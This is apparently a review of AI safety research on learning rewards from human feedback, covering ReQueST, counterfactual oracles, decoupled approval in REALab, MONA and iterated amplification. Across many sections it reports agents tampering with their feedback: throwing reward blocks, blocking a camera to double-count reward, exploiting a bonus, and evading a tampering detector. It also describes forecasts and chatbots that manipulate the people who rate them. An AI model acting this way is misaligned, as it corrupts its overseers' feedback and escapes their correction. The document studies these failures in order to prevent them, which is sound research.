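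Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, which produced 15,000 trajectories for the dynamics model. The reward model took ten hours of human work. One contractor watched short clips of imagined behaviour and drew a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 came from searches for behaviour with the highest and lowest predicted reward.

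In the version with the edge, the agent typically ate two of the three apples. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in the easiest arena it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes during exploration. Rahtz and colleagues also removed the trajectories with falls and repeated the whole procedure, and the safety of the deployed agent barely changed.

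In the version with the blocks, the standard agent barely attempted the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which fixed its reward at a high level for the rest of the episode. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its reward came from the contractors' curves, which gave the lowest score for approaching a block. It still touched the blocks sometimes, especially in small arenas where they were close to the apples.

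This protection depends on people recognising tampering when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues think that is reasonable for current tasks but may not be for future systems, and they suggest amplification as one way to help. They also note that the method relies to some extent on near misses. A robot that carries a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it lets go, so there may be few warning states to label.

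The agent failed for several reasons. The dynamics model sometimes produced blurred images in which apples appeared and disappeared, or the whole scene became a jumble of colours. The reward model then gave unstable scores, and occasionally failed to respond to a clearly visible apple. Rahtz and colleagues had also hand-written a bonus to reward eating. The agent received it when its predicted reward rose near an apple and then suddenly dropped. It found that it could collect the bonus repeatedly by approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

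It is also hard to know when to stop training. ReQueST is meant to let people check an agent before it acts in the real world, but the dynamics model was not accurate enough for a full rehearsal, and the reward model's error on held-out clips was a poor guide to the agent's performance. Rahtz and colleagues therefore chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge would not be an option for a real-world task.

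### Answers that nobody reads

Simulation helps when a supervisor can watch the behaviour and judge it. Forecasts are difficult because people may act on them and so change what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. If the oracle earns reward for being right, it may prefer a self-fulfilling answer, or one that persuades readers to give the oracle more power.

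Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody sees its answer. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. If the answer is hidden, an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle's accuracy. Otherwise the oracle's episode ends with zero reward, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts, and I_E is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if not. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting its honest expectation of F. Since only hidden answers count, its best answer is the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the prediction.

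Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast. If people see one, the profit will be 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast, a rule Armstrong and O'Rourke used in an experiment. Suppose also that the forecast F scores 100 − (F − o)², where o is the actual profit, and has a 1 per cent chance of being hidden.

| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Score if read answers counted | Profit if hidden | Score if hidden | Expected reward for the counterfactual oracle |
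|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 96.8 | 6 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 100 | 6 | 79.8 | 0.80 |

An ordinary oracle does best by forecasting 10.5, which comes true only because people believe it, while the counterfactual oracle does best by forecasting 6. A 1 per cent chance of being scored is enough to change the incentive, because the oracle gets no reward in the other 99 per cent of cases, whatever it forecasts.

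Hiding 1 per cent of answers produces only about 100 scores from 10,000 questions, and users lose those 100 answers. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 questions will produce no score. Collecting 500 scores takes about 50,000 questions. Hiding 10 per cent of answers would provide ten times as much data, but users would also lose ten times as many answers.

Users cannot recover a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first oracle could anticipate this and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Someone also has to find out the truth when the answer is hidden. For example, an oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if doctors still test the treatment in those cases.

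Even a perfect counterfactual forecast can be wrong once people read it. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts, but not when people did. For example, a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8 when people read it. Such an error is acceptable in a warning, which is most useful when people act on it and prevent what it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the model that the system plans with, so users need not lose any real answers.

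A system can predict what a human supervisor would say about a case if asked, while the supervisor judges only a random sample of cases. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes selecting the sample after the system has made its decisions. If the system cannot predict which cases will be selected, they will not differ systematically from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them should behave well in general. Christiano expects the labelling to be manageable because a capable learner can also use the unlabelled cases.

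The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds that the label must not depend on the system's output. The supervisor can look at the question but must answer it without seeing the system's answer, and a program then compares the two answers. The post disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their design is safe. For example, training might produce a system that aims for a good recorded score instead of an accurate answer. Such a system would behave just like one that aims for accuracy until it had an opportunity to tamper with the scoring.

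A reader commenting on the post raises the problem of several oracles running at once. If two firms each hide 1 per cent of their forecasts independently, then when one firm's forecast is hidden, the other's is still public 99 per cent of the time. Each oracle therefore learns from a world that the other has influenced. The firms could avoid this by using the same random draw, but they would have to cooperate.

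### How reliable are judgements about imagined outcomes?

A supervisor who watches a simulation is judging the dynamics model's prediction, which may be wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which a faulty model lets an agent pass through a wall. A person asked which of two routes is better may choose the one through the wall because it is shorter. This preference is sensible, but it rewards the agent for exploiting the model's error.

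Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest asking people which route is more physically realistic, and using the answers to correct the dynamics model. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 observed transitions. Correcting an existing model took far fewer comparisons. Accuracy on ten-by-ten mazes rose from 88 to 97 per cent with 1,600 comparisons, concentrated where the model was most uncertain. But a program with access to the true dynamics made all the comparisons, so the experiments do not show how well people would do.

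Queries can also be too strange to judge. A search for the most informative trajectory tends to move away from anything the supervisor has seen. In the racing game, Reddy and colleagues found that the search produced incomprehensible scenes even when λ was high. They had to start each query from a real state and keep it close to the dynamics model's predictions. This made the queries easier to understand but limited how unusual they could be. In the navigation task, though, ReQueST needed unrealistic queries to find the trap.

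In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) replace ReQueST's search with a person who plays the racing game inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, where crashes do no harm. The person then compares pairs of clips of their play and gives a reason for each choice. A preference counts for more if the reason is that the other clip was unsafe. In experiments with real users, this took much less computation than other ways of generating clips and sometimes led to better driving. Giving safety reasons could make the deployed agent safer in ways users cared about, though it sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety. Unlike ReQueST's search, which looks for whatever the current reward model gets wrong, a player tries only what occurs to them.

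Better simulators should reduce the problems with false and blurred predictions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes an agent that improves on the behaviour in its training data by practising entirely inside a learned simulator. However, its reward model learns from rewards in a dataset, so nobody has to judge the imagined behaviour.

Even with a perfect simulator, people might not know what they will want. The experiments with apples provide little evidence about this, because the contractors followed detailed instructions. They drew a height of 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one, −10 at the edge, and zero when a clip was too blurred to follow. The results show that people can apply a rule to imperfect video, but not that they can predict how they would feel about an outcome.

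The gap matters more when a system gives advice. According to *RLHS* (2025), developers of shopping assistants and similar chatbots typically collect ratings straight after the conversation, before the user knows how the advice turned out. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making the user too optimistic about a purchase. The paper proposes simulating what happens next. A real or simulated user buys the product, a model generates the outcome, such as whether the product has the features the user wanted, and then the evaluator gives a rating.

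Showing evaluators a simulated outcome removes the incentive to raise false hopes if the simulation is accurate. But reading that a product lacks a feature is different from living without that feature for a year, and the evaluator may itself be a language model. Developers could instead wait for ratings from people who have lived with the real outcome, but for a transit network that would again mean a ten-year delay. Waiting also gives a deployed system time to influence the people who will rate it.

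## Does decoupling keep an agent from tampering with its feedback?

Decoupling removes an agent's incentive to tamper if tampering raises every rating by the same amount. If tampering raises only the rating of the tampering action itself, decoupling works only for an agent that rarely tampers to begin with. Most of the evidence concerns decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020. It needs no simulator, and the agent does not have to wait for a person's rating before it acts.

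### From approval-directed agents to decoupled approval

An agent that pursues a goal has a reason to change its overseer's opinions whenever doing so would help it reach the goal. The approval-directed agent that Christiano proposed in 2014 has no such reason, because it chooses among its current options only by how its overseer would rate each one. Manipulating the overseer is one of those options, so if the overseer would rate it poorly, the agent does something else, even if manipulation would lead to better ratings later.

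The drawback is that the agent does only what looks good to the overseer. In chess, it would pass over a winning move if the overseer could not see its point. Christiano accepted this limit partly because he expected mistakes to do less harm. An overseer who rated actions carelessly would get a half-hearted agent, but probably not one that worked against them.

The agent needs examples of ratings to learn to predict them. Christiano sketched a version in which the overseer could enter a rating for any action at any time. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* later adapted the proposal to episodic reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from repeated, separate attempts at a task. Uesato and colleagues then added a rule for choosing which action to rate.

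They analysed the rule in a model of corrupt feedback from a companion paper, *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). In state s, the agent takes an action a and also submits a query k, which is the action it wants rated. The supervisor's rating of the query is δ(s, k). Meanwhile, the action changes the state to s′, and the agent receives

d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

The corruption function c depends on the new state because the action may have changed the supervisor or the equipment that carries the rating. Under coupled feedback, k always equals a.

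Since the no-free-lunch theorem rules out learning when any corruption is possible, Uesato and colleagues restrict c to a simple form:

d̃ = δ(s, k) + c_s′

The offset c_s′ can be any size but is the same for every query, as when an agent can press a button that adds ten points to every rating.

### How decoupled approval works

The simplest version modifies policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that make an action more likely in proportion to the reward it receives. Each step of training goes as follows:

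1. The agent observes the current state s.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out one of them, a, and submits the other, k, as a query.
3. The supervisor rates k, and the agent receives the possibly corrupted rating d̃.
4. The training algorithm updates the policy's parameters θ using only the query:

θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s)

Here α is the step size, and the gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. Setting k equal to a gives the ordinary algorithm.

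The update is myopic, meaning the agent gets no credit for later ratings. Approval already includes an action's expected consequences, so adding later approval would count those consequences twice. It would also credit an action with any inflated ratings that followed it.

Because the queries come from the agent's policy, the supervisor mostly rates actions the agent is likely to take, in states it reaches. This should make learning more efficient than in the 2017 scheme, where the supervisor rates randomly chosen states. The supervisor can also rate the queries later, while the agent carries on.

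Suppose the agent has two actions and chooses them equally often. "Work" has an approval of 1. "Tamper" has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to any rating that arrives.

| Action taken | Action rated | Supervisor's rating | Rating received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 |

Under coupled feedback, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled feedback, all four combinations are equally common. Working averages (1 + 11)/2 = 6 and tampering averages (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Tampering adds 5 to both averages, so the difference between them is still 1, as it would be with honest ratings.

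The general proof splits the expected update into two parts:

E[d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

In the last term, the expectation of a product has become a product of expectations. This is allowed because the offset depends on the action taken, and the agent drew the query independently of that action. The final factor is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ_k π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

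The probabilities of the actions must add up to 1, so an offset that pushes every action up equally has no effect on average. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering.

This result holds for any policy, including a neural network, but it covers only the expected update, not the final behaviour. Uesato and colleagues proved that when a policy mixes two fixed policies in varying proportions, the expected update never reduces approval. They could not prove that a neural network would reach the best policy, but such a proof is rarely possible for ordinary policy gradients either.

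Individual updates can also be very noisy. In the example, each rating is 5 above or below its action's average, while the averages differ by only 1. The agent would need about 200 ratings of each action to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.5. Without tampering, one rating of each would be enough. The noise decreases as the agent learns to tamper less.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

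Q-learning keeps a running estimate Q(s, k) of each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The decoupled version updates the estimate for the query:

Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α d̃

Decoupled feedback can still teach the agent to tamper. At each step, the agent draws its action and its query independently, but from the same policy, which changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more and asks about tampering more. Tampering therefore receives most of its ratings while ratings are inflated.

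To see how large this effect can be, suppose the agent in the example tampers 90 per cent of the time in one period and 10 per cent in another of equal length. The average offset is 9 in the first period and 1 in the second. Nine-tenths of the queries about tampering come from the first period, so their average offset is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, compared with 1.8 for queries about work. The average feedback is then 8.2 for tampering and 2.8 for work, even though the agent's queries never influenced the offset.

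Uesato and colleagues correct for this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query:

α = α₀ / (M(s) · π(k | s))

Here α₀ is a constant and M(s) is the number of visits to the state so far. Rare queries now produce larger updates than common ones. In the example, both periods count equally for both actions, so each action's average offset is 5 and work is ahead again, 6 to 5. This reweighting is a form of importance sampling. Policy gradients do not need a separate correction, because ∇ log π equals ∇π/π, which already divides by the probability.

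Dividing by a very small probability would produce very large updates, so the algorithm sets a minimum probability of asking about each action. The agent can ask about an action without taking it, so it can stop experimenting with its behaviour while it continues to experiment with its queries.

Uesato and colleagues proved that, with the correction, the difference between the estimates for any two actions in a state, Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′), converges to the true difference in approval, δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′), so the agent ends up ranking its actions as the supervisor would. The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, with a separate estimate stored for each state-action pair.

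They also ran each algorithm 100 times on a task much like the example, with random starting estimates. With the correction, the decoupled Q-learning agent preferred the right action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none with coupled approval. The decoupled policy-gradient agent succeeded in 95 runs. In the other five, it started with such a strong preference for tampering that it tried the alternative too rarely to learn.

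A broader test used 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The offsets were much larger than the true rewards. Decoupled policy gradients achieved at least 80 per cent of the approver's return in every world, while coupled approval did so in 35 per cent.

### When tampering inflates its own rating

The proofs assume that the offset is the same for every query, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. An assistant that puts its user in a good mood may raise all its ratings about equally. But an assistant might also persuade its user that persuasion is helpful, which would raise only the rating of persuasion. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing".

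Suppose that tampering now adds 10 only to queries about tampering. Let p be the probability that the agent tampers. A query about work always receives 1. A query about tampering receives 10 if the agent tampers on that step and 0 otherwise, which averages 10p. If the agent chooses both actions equally often, tampering averages 5 and work averages 1, so decoupling fails. Work has the higher average only if 10p is less than 1, meaning the agent tampers less than 10 per cent of the time.

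Training then pushes the agent further from the 10 per cent mark, whichever side it starts on. An agent that tampers 20 per cent of the time receives an average of 2 for tampering, so it tampers more, which raises the average further. An agent that tampers 5 per cent of the time receives an average of 0.5 and gradually stops. Coupled feedback doesn't protect an agent that rarely tampers, because tampering receives 10 no matter how often the agent does it.

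The threshold also depends on how strong the tampering is. If tampering added 1,000 to its own rating, the agent would have to tamper less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A more capable agent might find stronger forms of tampering, and would then need to start with a lower rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to prove a weaker guarantee for agents that are unlikely to choose self-aggrandizing actions, but they leave this to future work.

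Decoupling can also fail when the offset that tampering adds depends on the rating. Suppose the true ratings are 1 for work and 0 for tampering, and the agent does each equally often. If tampering overwrote every rating with a 10, decoupled feedback would average 5.5 for work and 5 for tampering, which is still the right order. But if tampering flipped the sign of each rating and multiplied it by ten, work would average (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 and tampering would average 0, so the agent would learn to tamper.

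### The REALab experiment

In most simulated environments, the agent can't tamper with its reward because nothing in the simulation can affect the channel that delivers it. Kumar and colleagues built REALab to remove this protection. Feedback in REALab passes through registers, which are objects in the simulated world that store a number. The main kind is a pair of blocks, and the number is the distance between them along one axis. A program acting as supervisor records a rating by moving one block, and the agent then reads the distance.

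The agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object. If it moves the block that the supervisor's program uses to record ratings, only the next reading is wrong, because the program puts the block back when it records the next rating. If it moves the other block, every later reading is wrong. Kumar and colleagues intended REALab as a "unit test", a basic check that developers could run on an agent design before using it where real tampering is possible.

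Uesato and colleagues ran their main experiment on a task called Unlock Door. The agent sees a room from a first-person view and collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. Each result is an average over two training runs, or "seeds", with 5,000 evaluation episodes.

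| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
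| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards learned from true rewards that did not pass through the blocks. It had nothing to gain from moving them, so its tampering rate of 6 per cent is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled policy gradients matched this rate. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs for every agent except the standard one, so the drop from 18 to 6 per cent is probably real, although two runs is a small sample. The difference in return between 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to be meaningful.

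Decoupled Q-learning still tampered twice as often as the agent with secure rewards. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the importance-sampling correction may work less well when a neural network estimates the values, because the proof assumes a separate estimate for each action.

The detector was a neural network that Uesato and colleagues trained on labelled examples of tampering. When tested on a standard agent that was not in its training data, it caught every episode with tampering. They then penalised an agent whenever the detector indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability of tampering was above 50 per cent. The agent eventually learned to bypass the detector, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without triggering this cutoff.

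A tampering detector may be more useful for deciding whether to release a trained agent. But Uesato and colleagues warn that if developers also use it during training, the agent may only learn to avoid detection, and the developers may wrongly conclude that they have fixed the problem. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with decoupling, so that undetected tampering at least brings the agent no extra reward.

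The approval in this experiment came from a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. Developers with secure access to true rewards would not need decoupled approval, so the result shows what happens if accurate approval is available, not how to get it. The network also rated every query over about 100 million steps of training, which people could not do. Uesato and colleagues point out that earlier approval-based methods learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those methods used coupled feedback.

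Even the network's approval was not quite right, because it rated each action as if an expert would take over afterwards. An action that is excellent when an expert follows it up may be a poor choice for an agent that can't. Ideally, ratings would reflect what this agent would do next, but then the supervisor would have to keep revising them as the agent improved, which people may find unnatural.

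Uesato and colleagues doubt that REALab satisfies their assumption about offsets, since physical interference with blocks may not affect every query equally. The low tampering rate in their experiment suggests that decoupling can still limit tampering when the assumption doesn't fully hold, but it doesn't show how large the violation can be.

### How much is due to myopia?

Most of the reduction in tampering came from switching from standard reinforcement learning to coupled approval with policy gradients, which cut the rate from 78 to 18 per cent. Decoupling then reduced it to 6 per cent. The switch to approval also made the agent myopic and replaced the reward for the present step with a rating from a network that already encoded knowledge of the task. Every agent in the experiment that used decoupled feedback was also myopic, so the results do not show what decoupling would do alone.

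A myopic agent gets no credit for later ratings, so it does not go out of its way to reach a register. With coupled approval, the agent collected apples as intended until it came across a register on its route. It then threw the block to get a high reading and went back to the apples. Decoupling removed the reward for this kind of tampering.

Decoupling made no clear difference on another REALab task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others. The standard agent tampered in 68 per cent of episodes, while every approval-based agent, coupled or decoupled, tampered in 1 to 3 per cent. The approval network had learned to rate tampering low here. Uesato and colleagues think this may have been enough to deter the myopic agents, or may have made tampering harder to discover.

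Myopia is a weaker safeguard when a single action can have large effects. People can rate an instruction such as "fetch the cup" more easily than a motor command, so practical systems would probably choose between high-level actions like this. But one such action might set off a long sequence of steps that ends in tampering. The agent could then benefit from tampering without planning ahead, and only decoupling would remove the incentive.

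Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied myopia without decoupling. Their method, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", trains each action on

r = r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. They prove that such an agent has an incentive to influence the current state and the current rewards, but not any later ones. It therefore gains nothing from early steps that set up a later exploit, even if the overseer would never have noticed the exploit.

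They tested this in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. With a planning horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera. The approval came from a program that could do the task properly. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors, the agent performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera. The paper also applies the method to language models.

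The proof leaves the agent one incentive, which is to influence the rating of its current action. Decoupling can remove this incentive when the distortion comes from carrying out the action, but not when the query itself misleads the supervisor. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain why its action is a good idea may make this kind of exploit more likely.

Farquhar and colleagues also warn against basing approval on what happens after the action. One design, which they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval, has a frozen copy of the agent finish the task and uses the result to rate the action. In an experiment with language models, they found that the agent can learn to take actions that lead the frozen copy into an exploit. *RLHS* recommends showing evaluators a simulated outcome to prevent false hopes, but this finding counts against doing so. Farquhar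 and colleagues prefer to have people predict the consequences and to use other methods against misleading actions.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the program's perfect approval with learned approval. One model predicted the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability that it belonged to the exploit, and the rating was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval in the original data.

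This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent mostly failed to do anything useful and had barely learned to push a box, so it had little chance to learn to block a camera.

### Removing an incentive is not the same as preventing harm

The decoupled agents in Unlock Door had no reason to avoid the blocks, because the network that rated them ignored tampering. Uesato and colleagues expected such agents not to pursue tampering, but not necessarily to avoid it. Suppose tampering in the earlier example also got the work done, so both actions had an approval of 1. Coupled feedback would give 1 for work and 11 for tampering. Decoupled feedback would give 6 for each, so training would not discourage tampering.

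*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) places decoupled approval in a more general framework that makes this limit explicit. They call a part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They train the agent to ignore any benefit it would get by changing those beliefs, rather than trying to specify which beliefs a user should have.

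Path-specific objectives compare each action with a default action. The agent's objective is the return its action would bring if the delicate part of the world turned out as it would have under the default. A recommendation system would get credit for showing an article that suits the user's present tastes, but not for changing those tastes to make later articles easier to choose. Decoupled approval similarly breaks the link between the rated action and the corruption of the feedback, because a separately drawn action determines the corruption.

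Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot measure the effect this objective requires, so developers need a causal model of how the agent's actions affect the user. Errors in that model could restore the incentive. Decoupled approval is easier to apply because it only requires sampling a second action from the policy, but it relies on the supervisor to judge long-term consequences.

Both approaches assume that the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that an agent that does not try to change it is unlikely to damage it by accident. The 2022 paper compares this to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but is unlikely to open through random fumbling. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions. The paper says that earlier methods relied on this assumption implicitly, and that proving a system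 stable is an open problem.

Neither *MONA* nor the 2022 paper repeated the REALab comparison between coupled and decoupled approval, and Heath's experiments did not separate the action from the query. Kumar and colleagues built REALab on an internal DeepMind simulator, so other researchers would probably have to build their own version to check the result.

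## How does iterated amplification produce a training signal?

Decoupled approval assumes that the supervisor rates actions accurately, and iterated amplification is a way to make those ratings more accurate. Christiano and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the answers an expert reached with help from several copies of the model. They suggested but did not test the version closest to reward learning, in which a person and the copies rate the model's behaviour and the model learns to get high ratings.

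### How the person and the model work together

Let H be the human expert and X the model. Amplify^H(X) is the combined system of H and several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H asks one copy of X a subquestion Q₁ and gets an answer A₁. H then asks another copy a second subquestion, which may depend on the first answer, and so on. After k subquestions, H gives the final answer A.

At the start of training, X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to answer those. H can then answer slightly harder questions by giving X the easy parts, and X learns to answer the harder questions too.

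If H had to take part in every training example, this would take far too much of a person's time. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to imitate H's part of the work. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and a program stores each transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A).
2. H′ learns from the transcripts to predict which subquestions H asks and what final answer H gives.
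3. H′ takes H's place. It answers many new questions with help from X, and the program stores each question and answer as a pair (Q, A).
4. X learns to predict A from Q by supervised learning, which means training on examples with known answers.

H′ needs much less data than X because it only learns how to split questions and combine answers. In the transit example, it would have to learn that a question about construction costs requires looking for comparable projects, but not what any project costs. H′ needs new transcripts throughout training because, if it were trained only on transcripts of H dealing with nonsense from an untrained X, it could not predict what H does with good answers.

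The method can also handle material that is too long for H to read. For example, H might be able to split the question "What are the largest risks in this design?" without reading a hundred-page design document, and then split the parts further until each depends on a single fact. X, however, processes the whole document. In the experiments, X did this once and reused the result for many questions, which made training about ten times faster.

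### A worked example

One of the test problems involves a permutation σ, a rule that sends each item in a set to some item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. The question is where x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σᵏ(x). H can look up a single application, and splits anything longer roughly in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

For example, the fifth power becomes σ⁵(x) = σ(σ²(σ²(x))). Suppose σ moves eight numbers around the loop 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 5 → 8 → 3 → 6 → 1, and H has to answer the question "What is σ⁵(1)?" H asks one copy of X for σ²(1) and gets 7, then asks another copy for σ²(7) and gets 5. H then looks up σ(5), which is 8. Counting five steps around the loop from 1 gives the same answer.

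H never has to work out σ² in this example, but X must already know how. Each range of powers depends on the one before it:

| Powers in the question | What H needs |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Lookups only |
| 4 to 7 | Powers 2 and 3 from X |
| 8 to 15 | Powers 4 to 7 from X |
| 16 to 31 | Powers 8 to 15 from X |
| 32 to 63 | Powers 16 to 31 from X |

Once X can answer questions about powers 2 and 3 by itself, Amplify^H(X) can answer questions about powers 4 to 7. After X learns those answers, Amplify^H(X) can answer questions about powers 8 to 15. The training target therefore improves whenever X does, until several copies of X with H's guidance do no better than one copy alone.

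Mistakes can also spread from easier questions to harder ones. Suppose X gets 1 per cent of questions about powers 2 and 3 wrong. A question about powers 4 to 7 needs two correct answers from X, so the combined system gets about 2 per cent of those wrong. If X copied the combined system perfectly and the errors were independent, the error rate would roughly double at each level and reach about 15 per cent for powers 32 to 63.

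In the experiments, X kept training on every level, so it could correct early mistakes later. Christiano and colleagues took the subanswers from an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest version, because early tests suggested this made training more stable.

### Why X does not keep the decomposition

Without training, copies of H could answer a question about the 63rd power by splitting it all the way down. This would take 31 copies: one at the top, then two, four, eight and sixteen. Another level would bring the total to 63. X learns to approximate the whole team's answer in one pass. Each round of training adds only one level of splitting, because X already approximates everything below it.

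The decomposition serves only to generate training data, and X can solve the problem another way. In the eight-number loop, for example, X might learn that eight steps lead back to the start, so 63 steps have the same effect as seven. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. The drawback is that X's answer doesn't include subquestions and subanswers that a person could check.

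### Results on five tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five problems, with a hand-coded program in place of the human expert:

| Task | What X had to answer | Queries to the expert program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable, given a list of definitions that refer to one another? | 6,000 |
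| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y in a network? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern with gaps? | 10,000 |

Training began with problems of size 8. The size increased, up to 64, whenever X predicted at least 85 per cent of its training answers correctly. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than the same kind of model trained on the true answers.

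Iterated amplification needed about twice as much computation per question. The program ran X and H′ between three and ten times to generate each answer. X then trained on that answer about ten times, so generating the data took about as much computation as training on it.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the expert. Iterated amplification reduced the expert's work, but not the total amount of training data. X needed slightly more training steps than under supervised learning, using examples that H′ and X generated themselves.

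The shortest-path task shows that a subquestion does not have to be easier than the original. To find the first step from x to y, the expert program asks X the same question. It then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both suggestions are neighbours of x, it asks X how far each one is from y and returns the closer one. The result can be better than X's first suggestion even when X is unreliable, and this improvement is enough for X to learn from.

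Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications:

- A program did the splitting. The experiments therefore do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier decompositions that people would produce. *Do decomposition and model assistance improve human judgement?* below covers the evidence on this. Some researchers doubt that every task will split: *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) instead divides the supervision among experts in different fields.
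- Every task had a correct answer that a program could compute. This made it easy to measure success, but the method is meant for tasks where no such program exists.
- X learned to predict answers. For many important uses, Christiano and colleagues expect developers to learn a reward function from Amplify^H(X) and train X to maximise it.
- The training questions already included the subquestions that H would ask. In a realistic setting, developers would start with the questions they care about and have to work out which others to add.

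The permutation task shows why the choice of questions matters. Christiano and colleagues gave each of the five ranges of powers an equal share of the questions. If they had chosen powers uniformly from 2 to 63, more than half of the questions would have been about powers 32 to 63, and only 3 per cent would have been about powers 2 and 3, on which all the others depend.

The tasks were also favourable because the expert program received the true answer whenever it looked up a basic fact, such as the value of σ(5). The permutation rule is exact, so correct subanswers guarantee a correct final answer. They give no such guarantee when a planner splits a transit question into usefulness, cost and risk. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, which announced the work, describes the idea as in its very early stages.

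### Expert Iteration and AlphaZero

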